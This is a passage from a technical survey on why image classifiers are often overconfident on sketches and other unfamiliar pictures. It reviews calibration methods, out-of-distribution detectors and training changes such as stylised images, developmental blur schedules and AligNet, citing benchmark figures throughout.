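| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% |

Confidence was too high on the noise, where no class could be right. But in every case it was lower than on familiar pictures, so it contained some information about whether a picture was familiar.

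### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar pictures

Pearce and his co-authors studied why softmax confidence works better than you would expect from the theorem. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. They report that softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% across different collections and networks, and that methods designed to detect unfamiliar pictures typically add only one to five percentage points.

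They explain this by writing each logit as

$$z_i = \|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $h$ is the list of features that the network computes just before the logits, $w_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. (The constant is small and left out.) The length $\|h\|$ is large when the network finds strong signs of the things it learned to recognise. If it halves, every gap between the logits halves too. With two classes, a gap of 5 becomes 2.5, and the confidence falls from 99% to 92%.

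Deep networks respond mainly to the features that separate their training classes. An unfamiliar picture rarely contains these features at full strength or in the usual combinations, so $h$ tends to be shorter and to point in an unusual direction. To check this, the researchers trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and then showed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence contained parts that resembled digits.

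The direction of $h$ matters because training spreads the class weights out almost evenly. If a picture has an unusual mixture of features, $h$ tends to point between the class weights, where confidence is low. The researchers trained small networks on three digits, with the class weights either fixed in one of several arrangements or left for training to adjust. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate on digits, but only those with evenly spaced or adjustable weights were good at separating digits from pictures of clothing.

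Unlimited growth of the logits seems to be a smaller problem for softmax confidence than *feature overlap*, in which familiar and unfamiliar pictures produce much the same final features. When a ResNet-18 was trained separately on five small image collections, a score based on the whole softmax output distinguished familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an average AUROC of 88.4%. Pearce and his colleagues attribute 7.4 points of the shortfall from 100% to feature overlap. They attribute the other 4.2 points to unfamiliar pictures landing in high-confidence regions beyond the training data, and to training classes that overlap.

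That division is only approximate. The researchers measured feature overlap as the error that remained after fitting a separate statistical model to the features, so any weakness in that model counts as overlap. The unfamiliar pictures came from unrelated collections, and they warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar picture. One example is a sketch of a horse shown to a network trained to recognise horses.

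Feature overlap is a plausible cause of confident mistakes on drawings. If a curved pen stroke produces the same features as a photograph of a hook, the network will be as confident about the drawing as about the photograph. This can happen without the logits growing beyond their normal range.

### Patterns that mean nothing to people

The best-known examples of misplaced confidence come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), which presents pictures that AlexNet classified as familiar objects with almost complete confidence, although people saw nothing recognisable in them. This is the reverse of the problem with silhouettes and sketches. The researchers created the pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which made random changes to a picture and kept those that raised the network's confidence in some class.

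One version of the experiment changed individual pixels and produced pictures that looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the classifier's median confidence across the thousand ImageNet-1k classes was 21.59%, although pictures for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The other version built regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds, the median was 88.11%, similar to the classifier's confidence on ordinary photographs, and many patterns reached at least 99.99%.

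The successful patterns often contained a recognisable part of an object in the class. The pattern for "baseball" had red stitching on white, the one for "starfish" had orange on blue, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers erased some of the repeated parts, confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had raised it even though real objects don't have that many. Nguyen and his co-authors inferred that the network had learned small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects, which fits later experiments with rearranged silhouettes.

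Dog and cat classes were harder to imitate. This may be because a pattern resembling one breed also raises the logits of similar breeds, so softmax divides the probability among them. Or the network may have learned those classes better because the training set had many pictures of dogs and cats.

These results are historical, and they are weak evidence of everyday error rates. The algorithm searched for the highest confidence it could find, whereas a person drawing a horse does not, so the 88.11% can't be taken as a network's usual confidence on drawings.

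### Confidence on sketches and renditions

Direct evidence suggests that classifiers' confidence falls on drawings, as Pearce's account would predict. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-Sketch, a benchmark that *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced.

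Across these and other datasets, the less familiar the pictures were, the closer the predictions came to the best guess a network could make without seeing the picture, except when the pictures were adversarial. For ImageNet-1k, that guess is roughly 0.1% for each class. Kang and colleagues traced the effect, mainly in networks trained on small pictures, to features that shrink in the later layers, so that the network's constants determine most of the output. This doesn't contradict Hein's theorem, because brightening a picture without limit enlarges the features, while replacing a photograph with something unfamiliar usually shrinks them.

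A classifier's confidence can fall and still be far too high. ResNet-50 is about 53 percentage points less accurate on sketches than on ordinary photographs, so its confidence would have to drop just as far to match its accuracy on both. A drop of 30 points would support Kang's finding but still leave the network badly overconfident. Kang and colleagues also compare averages for whole datasets, which don't show how confidence varies between images. An average of 50% could mean that every sketch gets 50%, or that half get 99% and half get 1%.

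*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) includes a test of an image-text model with uncertainty estimated by dropout, which means running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varies. This estimate serves the same purpose as softmax confidence, though it is a different measure. The table shows accuracy on the 10% of pictures with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

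| Pictures | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.6% | 27.4% |

On sketches, more than a quarter of the most confident tenth of answers were wrong. The result for renditions was better, perhaps partly because there were only 200 classes to choose from instead of 1,000. So unusual style alone doesn't make a model's most confident answers unreliable.

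### Are newer models still overconfident?

Some neural networks no longer fit the old description of them as overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older kinds of model, including ResNet, with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. If its confidence was too low throughout, it averaged about 77%.

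On altered or difficult photographs, including ImageNet-A, the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones became well calibrated or slightly overconfident, except for ConvNeXt, which stayed underconfident. Part of this improvement is luck. Accuracy falls faster than confidence on difficult pictures, so a model that starts out underconfident becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident.

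None of Hekler's ImageNet tests used drawings, but one of the eight tasks in Roschewitz and colleagues' study trained models on the photographs in DomainNet, which has 345 categories, and tested them on its other types of image, including sketches and paintings. Across the tasks, models that started from large pretrained networks such as CLIP were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. They were also more accurate, and high confidence is more likely to be justified when a model is more accurate.

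Overconfidence also depends on the kind of shift. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that a group of ImageNet models had reasonable confidence on ImageNet-A, where the right class is one of the models' options, but were extremely overconfident on ImageNet-O, whose pictures belong to none of those classes. The difference is probably larger than usual because of how ImageNet-O's makers selected its photographs.

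### Would lower confidence correct the answer?

Halving every logit in ResNet-50's result for the elephant-skinned cat lowers "Indian elephant" from 63.9% to about 30% and indri, a lemur, from 26.4% to 20%, while black swan rises from 9.6% to 12%. Each cat class gets about 0.04%. These figures assume that the remaining 0.1% was originally spread evenly over the other 997 classes. The lower confidence is a much better warning that the answer may be wrong, but the classifier still ranks Indian elephant first and indri second.

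Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the network's confidence in the winning class but not which class wins. This includes the growth in logits that cross-entropy encourages. Overconfidence therefore explains why a network may assign 99% to "hook" when shown a horse, but not why "hook" scored higher than "horse".

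## Can calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images help?

Calibration methods adjust a classifier's confidence, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to identify pictures it shouldn't classify. Researchers have developed both mostly on photographs, and drawings are harder to handle.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort a model's answers into $M$ groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

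$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 drawings with a confidence of 0.9 each and gets 30 right. All the labels fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.3 − 0.9| = 0.6, or 60 percentage points. If it labels another 100 drawings with a confidence of 0.5 each and gets 40 right, that group has a gap of 0.1. The ECE over all 200 drawings is the average of the two gaps, 0.35.

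A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The classifier got 70 of the 200 drawings right, so if it gave every drawing a confidence of 0.35, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which 70 answers to trust. The number of groups can also affect the ECE. For that reason, Roschewitz and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. It needs no groups, and it also rewards accuracy.

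### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared several ways to repair a network's confidence after training. The simplest was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled photographs that the network did not train on. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.94. A temperature of 2 halves the logits to 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers that probability to 0.74. A temperature below 1 raises it. Temperature scaling can therefore correct the confidence without changing which class the network picks.

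In "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks", temperature scaling had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in ten of 15 image tests. It reduced ECE from 5.48 to 1.86 points for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and from 16.53 to 1.26 for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of numbers instead of one, raised the second network's ECE to 25.49 points because it overfitted the images used to calibrate the network.

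These tests all assume that the pictures used to choose $T$ resemble those the classifier will see later. Drawings violate that assumption. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 photographs and 100 drawings, and gets 90 of the photographs and 30 of the drawings right. If the logits look alike, any method that sees only the logits must give both kinds of picture the same new confidence, although the right value is 0.9 for the photographs and 0.3 for the drawings. A compromise of 0.6 matches the accuracy over all 200 pictures, so the overall ECE is zero, but the confidence is 30 points too low for the photographs and 30 points too high for the drawings. To do better, a method needs information that distinguishes the two kinds of picture.

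### Label smoothing and ensembles

Label smoothing changes the training instead, by removing the reward for ever larger logits. Roschewitz and colleagues tested it on eight tasks at a strength of 0.05. It worked most consistently alongside entropy regularisation, an extra penalty on outputs that concentrate the probability on a few classes. For networks trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest ECE on shifted pictures in seven of the eight tasks when the confidence was not recalibrated afterwards. After recalibration with a method such as temperature scaling, no training loss was consistently better than plain cross-entropy. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing also makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence.

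An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. If three networks label a sketch "hook", "corkscrew" and "safety pin", each with a confidence of 0.9, the highest average is between 0.30 and 0.37, which is a clear warning. If all three label it "hook" with that confidence, the average stays at 0.9, even if that label is wrong. Ensembles therefore help only where the networks make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same photographs tend to make the same ones.

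Roschewitz and colleagues nevertheless found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted pictures than single models, whichever calibration method they used. Scaling each network's outputs before averaging them worked better on shifted pictures, while scaling the average worked better on familiar ones. Unlike temperature scaling, an ensemble can also change which label is chosen, but running three networks takes about three times as much computation as running one.

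### Does calibration survive a change of picture?

The best-known early study of this question is by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019). Roschewitz and colleagues cite it for the point that shift is a major problem for calibration. Hekler and colleagues summarise the older literature as showing that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift became more severe. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that newer designs, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors and kept more of that advantage under shift, so the problem seemed likely to shrink as models improved.

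In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling corrected their newest models' underconfidence on ordinary photographs, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 points. But it worsened calibration on heavily altered photographs. At the strongest level of noise, blur and similar damage, it raised the ECE of a transformer called EVA by 3.4 points. On ImageNet-A, it also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration, while ResNet-50 and an older vision transformer still benefited.

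This is probably because an underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence. The model is less accurate on difficult pictures, so the increase makes it overconfident on them.

Recalibration can also have almost no effect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, a temperature chosen on clean images changed the ECE under heavy cloud from 40.0 to 40.3 points. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. An output layer based on a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

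Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. They added photographs of unrelated textures to the pictures used for choosing the temperature, about one texture for every ten pictures, and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved the calibration of single models on shifted pictures across the eight tasks, including DomainNet, which tests models on sketches, paintings and other artwork. The paper averages over these picture types, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from drawings. Plain temperature scaling with the extra textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift.

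The textures probably work by raising the temperature, which lowers the confidence on every picture. That would explain why calibration on familiar pictures often got worse, and why photographs of textures helped even when the task was to assess mammograms. The textures often harmed ensembles, presumably because averaging had already lowered the confidence.

Ordinary classifiers are still poorly calibrated on sketches. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE of more than 55 points on ImageNet-Sketch for models whose only calibration came from their original training. For a network that gets 23% of the sketches right, as ResNet-50 did in an earlier comparison, this would mean an average confidence of at least 78%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. The paper's calibration method often reduced the ECE to below 15 points, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.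 That is a large improvement, but 15 points is still several times the error that temperature scaling leaves on ordinary photographs.

### Vision-language models

Image-text models are much better calibrated to begin with. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 3.92 points for an untuned model across ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. The paper is about prompt tuning, which adapts such a model with little computation by adjusting the text representations that it compares with pictures. Its method lowered the average to 2.03 points on the classes used for tuning, and the ECE on sketches from 3.94 to 2.02.

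The tuned model still got only 58.8% of those sketches right, but its confidence was a fairly accurate guide to how often it was wrong. Much of the difference from ordinary classifiers probably comes from the many drawings in the web data that models like this one learn from.

Adapting the model can spoil this advantage. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, note that tuning can make CLIP's confidence match its accuracy less closely, particularly on classes that the tuning didn't cover. Their method compares the original and tuned models' logits for each picture and uses the difference to choose a positive scaling factor for that picture. It can therefore scale the logits for a drawing and a photograph differently, which a single temperature can't do. Like temperature scaling, it doesn't change the predicted class.

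*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a correction for methods that adapt CLIP as it processes the test pictures. The correction moves the average spread of the probabilities back towards that of the unadapted model. On the same four ImageNet variants, it gave the lowest average ECE for every adaptation method in the comparison.

Both corrections use the original model as the guide, which is sensible only if its confidence is well calibrated. It usually is, but not on every kind of image. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the untuned model's ECE averaged 4.43 points over ten specialised image collections and ranged from 1.60 to 9.12.

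### Scores for unfamiliar pictures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each picture, and the system declines to answer if the score falls below a chosen threshold. The standard baseline, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the classifier's confidence as the score, known as the maximum softmax probability. This works because networks tend to be less confident about pictures that they misclassify or that show something new.

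The energy score uses the logits before the softmax discards their overall level:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Strictly speaking, the energy is the negative of this number. A picture with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a score of 4.07. A second picture, with logits of −1, −4 and −5, has a score of −0.93, although the softmax confidence is 0.94 for both. The second picture activates every class only weakly, which may mean that it shows none of them. But the training loss does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so only experiments can show whether the score helps.

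Most papers measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. The table shows the AUROC for some of them, with a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. All the unfamiliar pictures show things outside the network's classes. The harder sets for CIFAR-10 contain photographs of other objects, and the easier ones contain digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1k, the researchers sorted the sets by how well detectors did on them.

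| Method | CIFAR-10, harder | CIFAR-10, easier | ImageNet-1k, harder | ImageNet-1k, easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 88.1% | 91.0% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Logit normalisation | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |

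KNN measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the nearest training pictures, and ASH prunes the network's late activations before scoring. No method is best on every dataset; ASH, for example, is the best of these on ImageNet-1k and the worst on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling helps a little because it can change how pictures rank by confidence, though it can't change how classes rank within a picture. At a higher temperature, the classifier's confidence falls more for a picture with many unlikely alternatives to the top class than for a picture with one likely alternative.

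Logit normalisation changes training by dividing the logits by their Euclidean norm and a fixed constant before computing the loss. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 then have the same loss as logits of 8, 2 and 0, so training can reduce the loss only by changing their proportions. This should stop the growth in confidence that plain cross-entropy encourages. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the AUROC by 4 to 6 points over the baseline. On ImageNet-1k, it helped with the easier sets but did slightly worse than the baseline on the harder ones. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was almost unchanged.

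Another approach is to also train the network on outside pictures, teaching it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those pictures. In the *OpenOOD* comparison, this raised the AUROC on the harder sets from 88.0% to 94.8% for CIFAR-10, but only from 83.3% to 84.8% for a 200-class part of ImageNet. The choice of outside pictures matters a great deal for human-designed stimuli. If they included many drawings of unknown objects and the ordinary training set had no drawings of known objects, the network could learn to reject pictures because they are drawings, even when they show known objects.

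### Should a detector accept a drawing?

If a classifier's list of labels includes "cat" but not "giraffe", the detector should accept a drawing of a cat and reject a drawing of a giraffe. A detector that mainly measures how different a picture looks from the training photographs will reject both. The usual tests don't reveal this fault, because all their pictures of things on the list look like the training photographs.

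*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed tests that count pictures of known classes as familiar even when they look different from the training pictures. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits should accept photographs of house numbers but reject letters and clothes shown in the same style as the training digits. The energy score, which should be high only for familiar pictures, was high for all of them, so the system would have accepted the letters and clothes too.

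Their own score tries to remove the effect of style:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

Here $p(x)$ measures how common the picture's final features are among the training pictures, and $p(x_n)$ measures how common its style is, based on simple statistics from the network's first layer. Suppose a drawing of a cat has final features 100 times rarer than a typical photograph's and a style that is also 100 times rarer. The two effects cancel, so the drawing passes. If a drawing of a giraffe has the same style but final features 10,000 times rarer, its score stays low.

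Yang, Zhou and Liu found that this method clearly outperformed existing detectors on their benchmarks of digits, small photographs of objects and chest X-rays, but none of those tests uses drawings of objects. The formula also depends on style and content varying independently, and it can work only if the final features of a drawn cat still resemble those of a cat. That is doubtful for ordinary classifiers, since the late layers of VGG-16 represented drawings very differently from photographs.

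*OpenOOD v1.5* includes a full-spectrum test for ImageNet-1k, which adds the renditions of ImageNet-R, corrupted photographs and a newer set of ordinary photographs to the familiar pictures. The researchers found it a significant challenge for every method. However, pooling all the familiar pictures can hide poor results on artwork, because the AUROC for the pool is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. A detector that scored 80% on photographs and 48% on renditions would get about 69% on a pool with two photographs for each rendition.

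### Scoring known sketches against unknown objects

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested the different kinds of picture separately. They first collected 31,807 photographs of objects outside ImageNet-1k, taken from the larger collection that ImageNet-1k was drawn from so that they would look like ordinary ImageNet photographs. They spent about 26 hours choosing classes and checking images by hand, because older sets contained objects that ImageNet-1k does cover. They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. In each column of the table, the detector should score the known objects higher than the unknown ones.

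| Detector | Known objects in ordinary photographs | Known objects in renditions | Known objects in sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy score | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

Every figure for renditions and sketches is below 50%, which is worse than guessing. KNN scores a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one in almost three out of four pairs. ViM, which combines logits with the features used to compute them, is little better. Any threshold that rejects most of the unknown objects would reject even more of the sketches. The plain softmax baseline performs best on renditions and sketches, and the newer scores improve on it by less than one point on ordinary photographs.

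Other experiments in the paper support the view that these detectors respond strongly to appearance. A ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and zooming in lowered that only to 98%. But ViM, which had ranked the original photograph above 99% of the unknown objects, ranked the zoomed version above only 61.6% of them. With untrained networks, for which no picture is familiar, the detectors separated out unknown objects no better than chance, as they should. Yet they still tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones.

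The table doesn't quite settle the cat and giraffe case, though, because all the unknown objects are photographs, so only the sketches differ in style from the training images. If the unknown objects were sketches too, style would affect both groups to a largely similar degree, and the detectors might do better. A fair test would be to train a network on photographs of 900 ImageNet-1k classes, then check how well the detectors distinguish sketches of those classes from sketches of the other 100.

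Rejecting many sketches of known objects can also make sense, because the user is better off with no answer than with a drawn cat labelled as a corkscrew. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore scored the same detectors on a second task, failure detection, in which a detector should accept only the pictures that the network classifies correctly. On the mixture of sketches and unknown objects, the softmax baseline now reached 76.8%, compared with 70.9% for the energy score and 47.2% for KNN. It also beat all the other detectors on the remaining mixtures. Ordinary confidence is thus a moderately good guide to whether an answer on a sketch is right, even though it is useless for telling whether the sketched object is one the network was trained to recognise.

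The newer scores do badly on this task partly because they are too high for some pictures that the network misclassifies. The largest logit separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from unknown objects slightly better than the baseline did, but it didn't rank the unknown objects any lower. The improvement came from higher scores for familiar photographs that the network had misclassified, which a user would want to reject.

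Even a perfect failure detector would leave most sketches unlabelled, because it could reject the label "hook" for a horse but couldn't replace it with the right one. ResNet-50 gets about 229 of every 1,000 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch right, so the detector would accept those 229 answers and reject the other 771.

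## Which changes to training improve recognition?

A network has to learn something different to label the sketches that a detector would reject. Researchers have tried changing its training pictures, its training goal and the amount of data. These changes often raise scores on unusual pictures, but it is harder to tell whether the network has also improved on pictures unlike the new training material or has only become familiar with one more style.

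### Repainting the photographs

In 2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* introduced the best-known early method, training on a dataset called Stylized-ImageNet. The dataset gives every ImageNet-1k photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. In a photograph of a lemur, for example, unrelated brushwork replaces the texture of the fur, but the animal's outline mostly survives.

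A modified ResNet-50, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, was used to check that small details were no longer enough to identify the object in stylised pictures. When it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, its top five answers included the correct label for 70.0% of them. When it was trained and tested on stylised pictures, the figure was only 10.0%. The standard ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

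Training ResNet-50 only on stylised pictures greatly raised its shape bias but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training it on both sets and finishing on ordinary photographs avoided this drop, and accuracy was 76.7%.

The network trained on stylised pictures also did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion in the study, including noise and altered contrast, although its training included none of them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings are full of fine detail. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and Hutmacher (2021) found no clear correlation between a network's shape bias and its robustness to such distortions. They concluded that the variety of styles made networks robust and that the shape bias was a by-product.

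In Singer and colleagues' experiment, stylised training helped VGG-16 much more with careful line drawings than with looser sketches. Stylised training has little or no effect on anagram scores. It seems to help much more when a drawing keeps the contours of a photograph than when recognition depends on how the parts fit together.

### Starting with an infant's eyesight

Newborns have blurred vision with little contrast or colour, and their eyesight takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this process in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They combined published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule that degrades each training picture according to the network's simulated age. In one version, each pass through the training set stands for two months, so 25 years take 150 passes.

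The blur depends on visual acuity. For a picture $w$ pixels wide, its spread in pixels is

$$\sigma = \frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where $x$ is the acuity as a fraction of normal adult vision. For a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a spread of about 9 pixels, while normal adult vision gives 0.3, which is hardly any blur. Colour fades in gradually, as a mixture of a grey copy and the original.

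For contrast, the program splits the picture into waves of different widths and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

$$T = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C$ is the contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, $t$ is the age in months, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. If $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $C$ is 0, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The program deletes nothing once $C$ reaches 1. An object's overall structure tends to produce strong waves and its texture weak ones, so this step removes a lot of texture early in training.

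The largest experiments used ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 63.0% accuracy with a shape bias of 34%. One version of the diet raised accuracy to 65.0% and shape bias to 70%. A balanced version had a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy. A version that prioritised shape had a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range. Shape bias increased similarly with ImageNet-1k, a smaller version of ecoset and eight other network designs.

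Contrast mattered most, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. The contrast schedule alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three schedules together. When the researchers shuffled the levels of blur, contrast and colour over time, the shape bias was lower than with the natural order, so the variety of pictures can't fully explain the high shape bias.

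IllusionBench is a better test of the method. It is a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene together form one of 16 shapes. The table shows how often some of the models named the hidden shape.

| Model | Named the hidden shape |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, diet that favours accuracy | 16.4% |
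| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, diet that favours shape | 36.2% |

The training diet that favours shape quadrupled the ordinary network's score on pictures very unlike its training photographs, but the network still missed almost two-thirds of the shapes. This large gain came with a loss of accuracy on photographs, and the version that kept its accuracy did no better than CLIP. The stylised network's low score is further evidence that a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise whole shapes.

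IllusionBench may also suit this training. Its shapes are coarse patterns spread across a scene, and in earlier experiments with hidden figures, models found the figures much more easily when the picture was shrunk, which removes fine detail. A network that has learned to rely on coarse structure has an advantage on IllusionBench that it might not have on a thin pen drawing. The main tests of the diet included no line drawings or plain silhouettes, but they did include several kinds of noise absent from training. Under severe noise, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network.

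### Learning which things belong together

AligNet changes how a network organises pictures without altering the pictures themselves. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

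A public dataset called THINGS contains millions of human choices of this kind, but it covers only a few thousand pictures. Large networks that train on it directly overfit those pictures and forget much of what they knew. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, got around this in three steps:

1. They built a teacher by freezing a large image-text model from the SigLIP family and training a small adapter to rearrange its output to match the human choices. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of the test triplets. People disagree among themselves, so the highest achievable score is about 66.7%.
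2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, and drew sets of three in which two pictures were usually more closely related than the third. The teacher then gave each picture a probability of being the odd one out. This produced millions of artificial judgements about roughly a million photographs.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a process called distillation.

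The penalty in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{3} q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the teacher's probability that picture $i$ is the odd one out, and $p_i$ is the student's. If the teacher gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the penalty is about 0.34. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student also learns how uncertain each choice is. After this training, the students' uncertainty matched people's hesitation, measured by response times, much more closely.

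Retraining brought the models' similarity judgements much closer to people's. On triplets from broadly different categories, an ordinary vision transformer made the same choice as most people 36.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The retrained student models all scored between 65.7% and 68.6%.

Recognition also improved, though not as much. The researchers measured it by training a simple classifier on each network's features. Every model became more accurate, by up to 9.5 points, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Accuracy also rose on all four BREEDS benchmarks, in which a model is trained on some subgroups of a category and tested on others. When the classifier had only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

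BREEDS and ImageNet-A consist of photographs, so these gains are evidence that the models recognise unfamiliar animals and scenes better, but not that they recognise drawings better. Training a model to represent a dog as more like a fish than a car won't help much if it extracts the features of a hook from a few pen strokes. The student models also learned from a large model trained on captioned web images, so some of their improvement may come from that model's broader training and not from the human judgements.

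### Classifying and generating together

Another proposal is to train a classifier to model the pictures themselves as well as their labels. An ordinary classifier learns only how probable each label is for a given picture. A generative model learns how probable the picture is, and can use this to produce new ones. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, combined the two aims in one network, using the same logits $z_k$ for both. The softmax gives the label probabilities as usual, and the log-probability of the picture $x$ is

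$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is a constant that nobody can calculate exactly. The first term is the energy score from OOD detection. Unlike ordinary training, this method pushes the score up for real photographs and down for pictures that the model generates itself.

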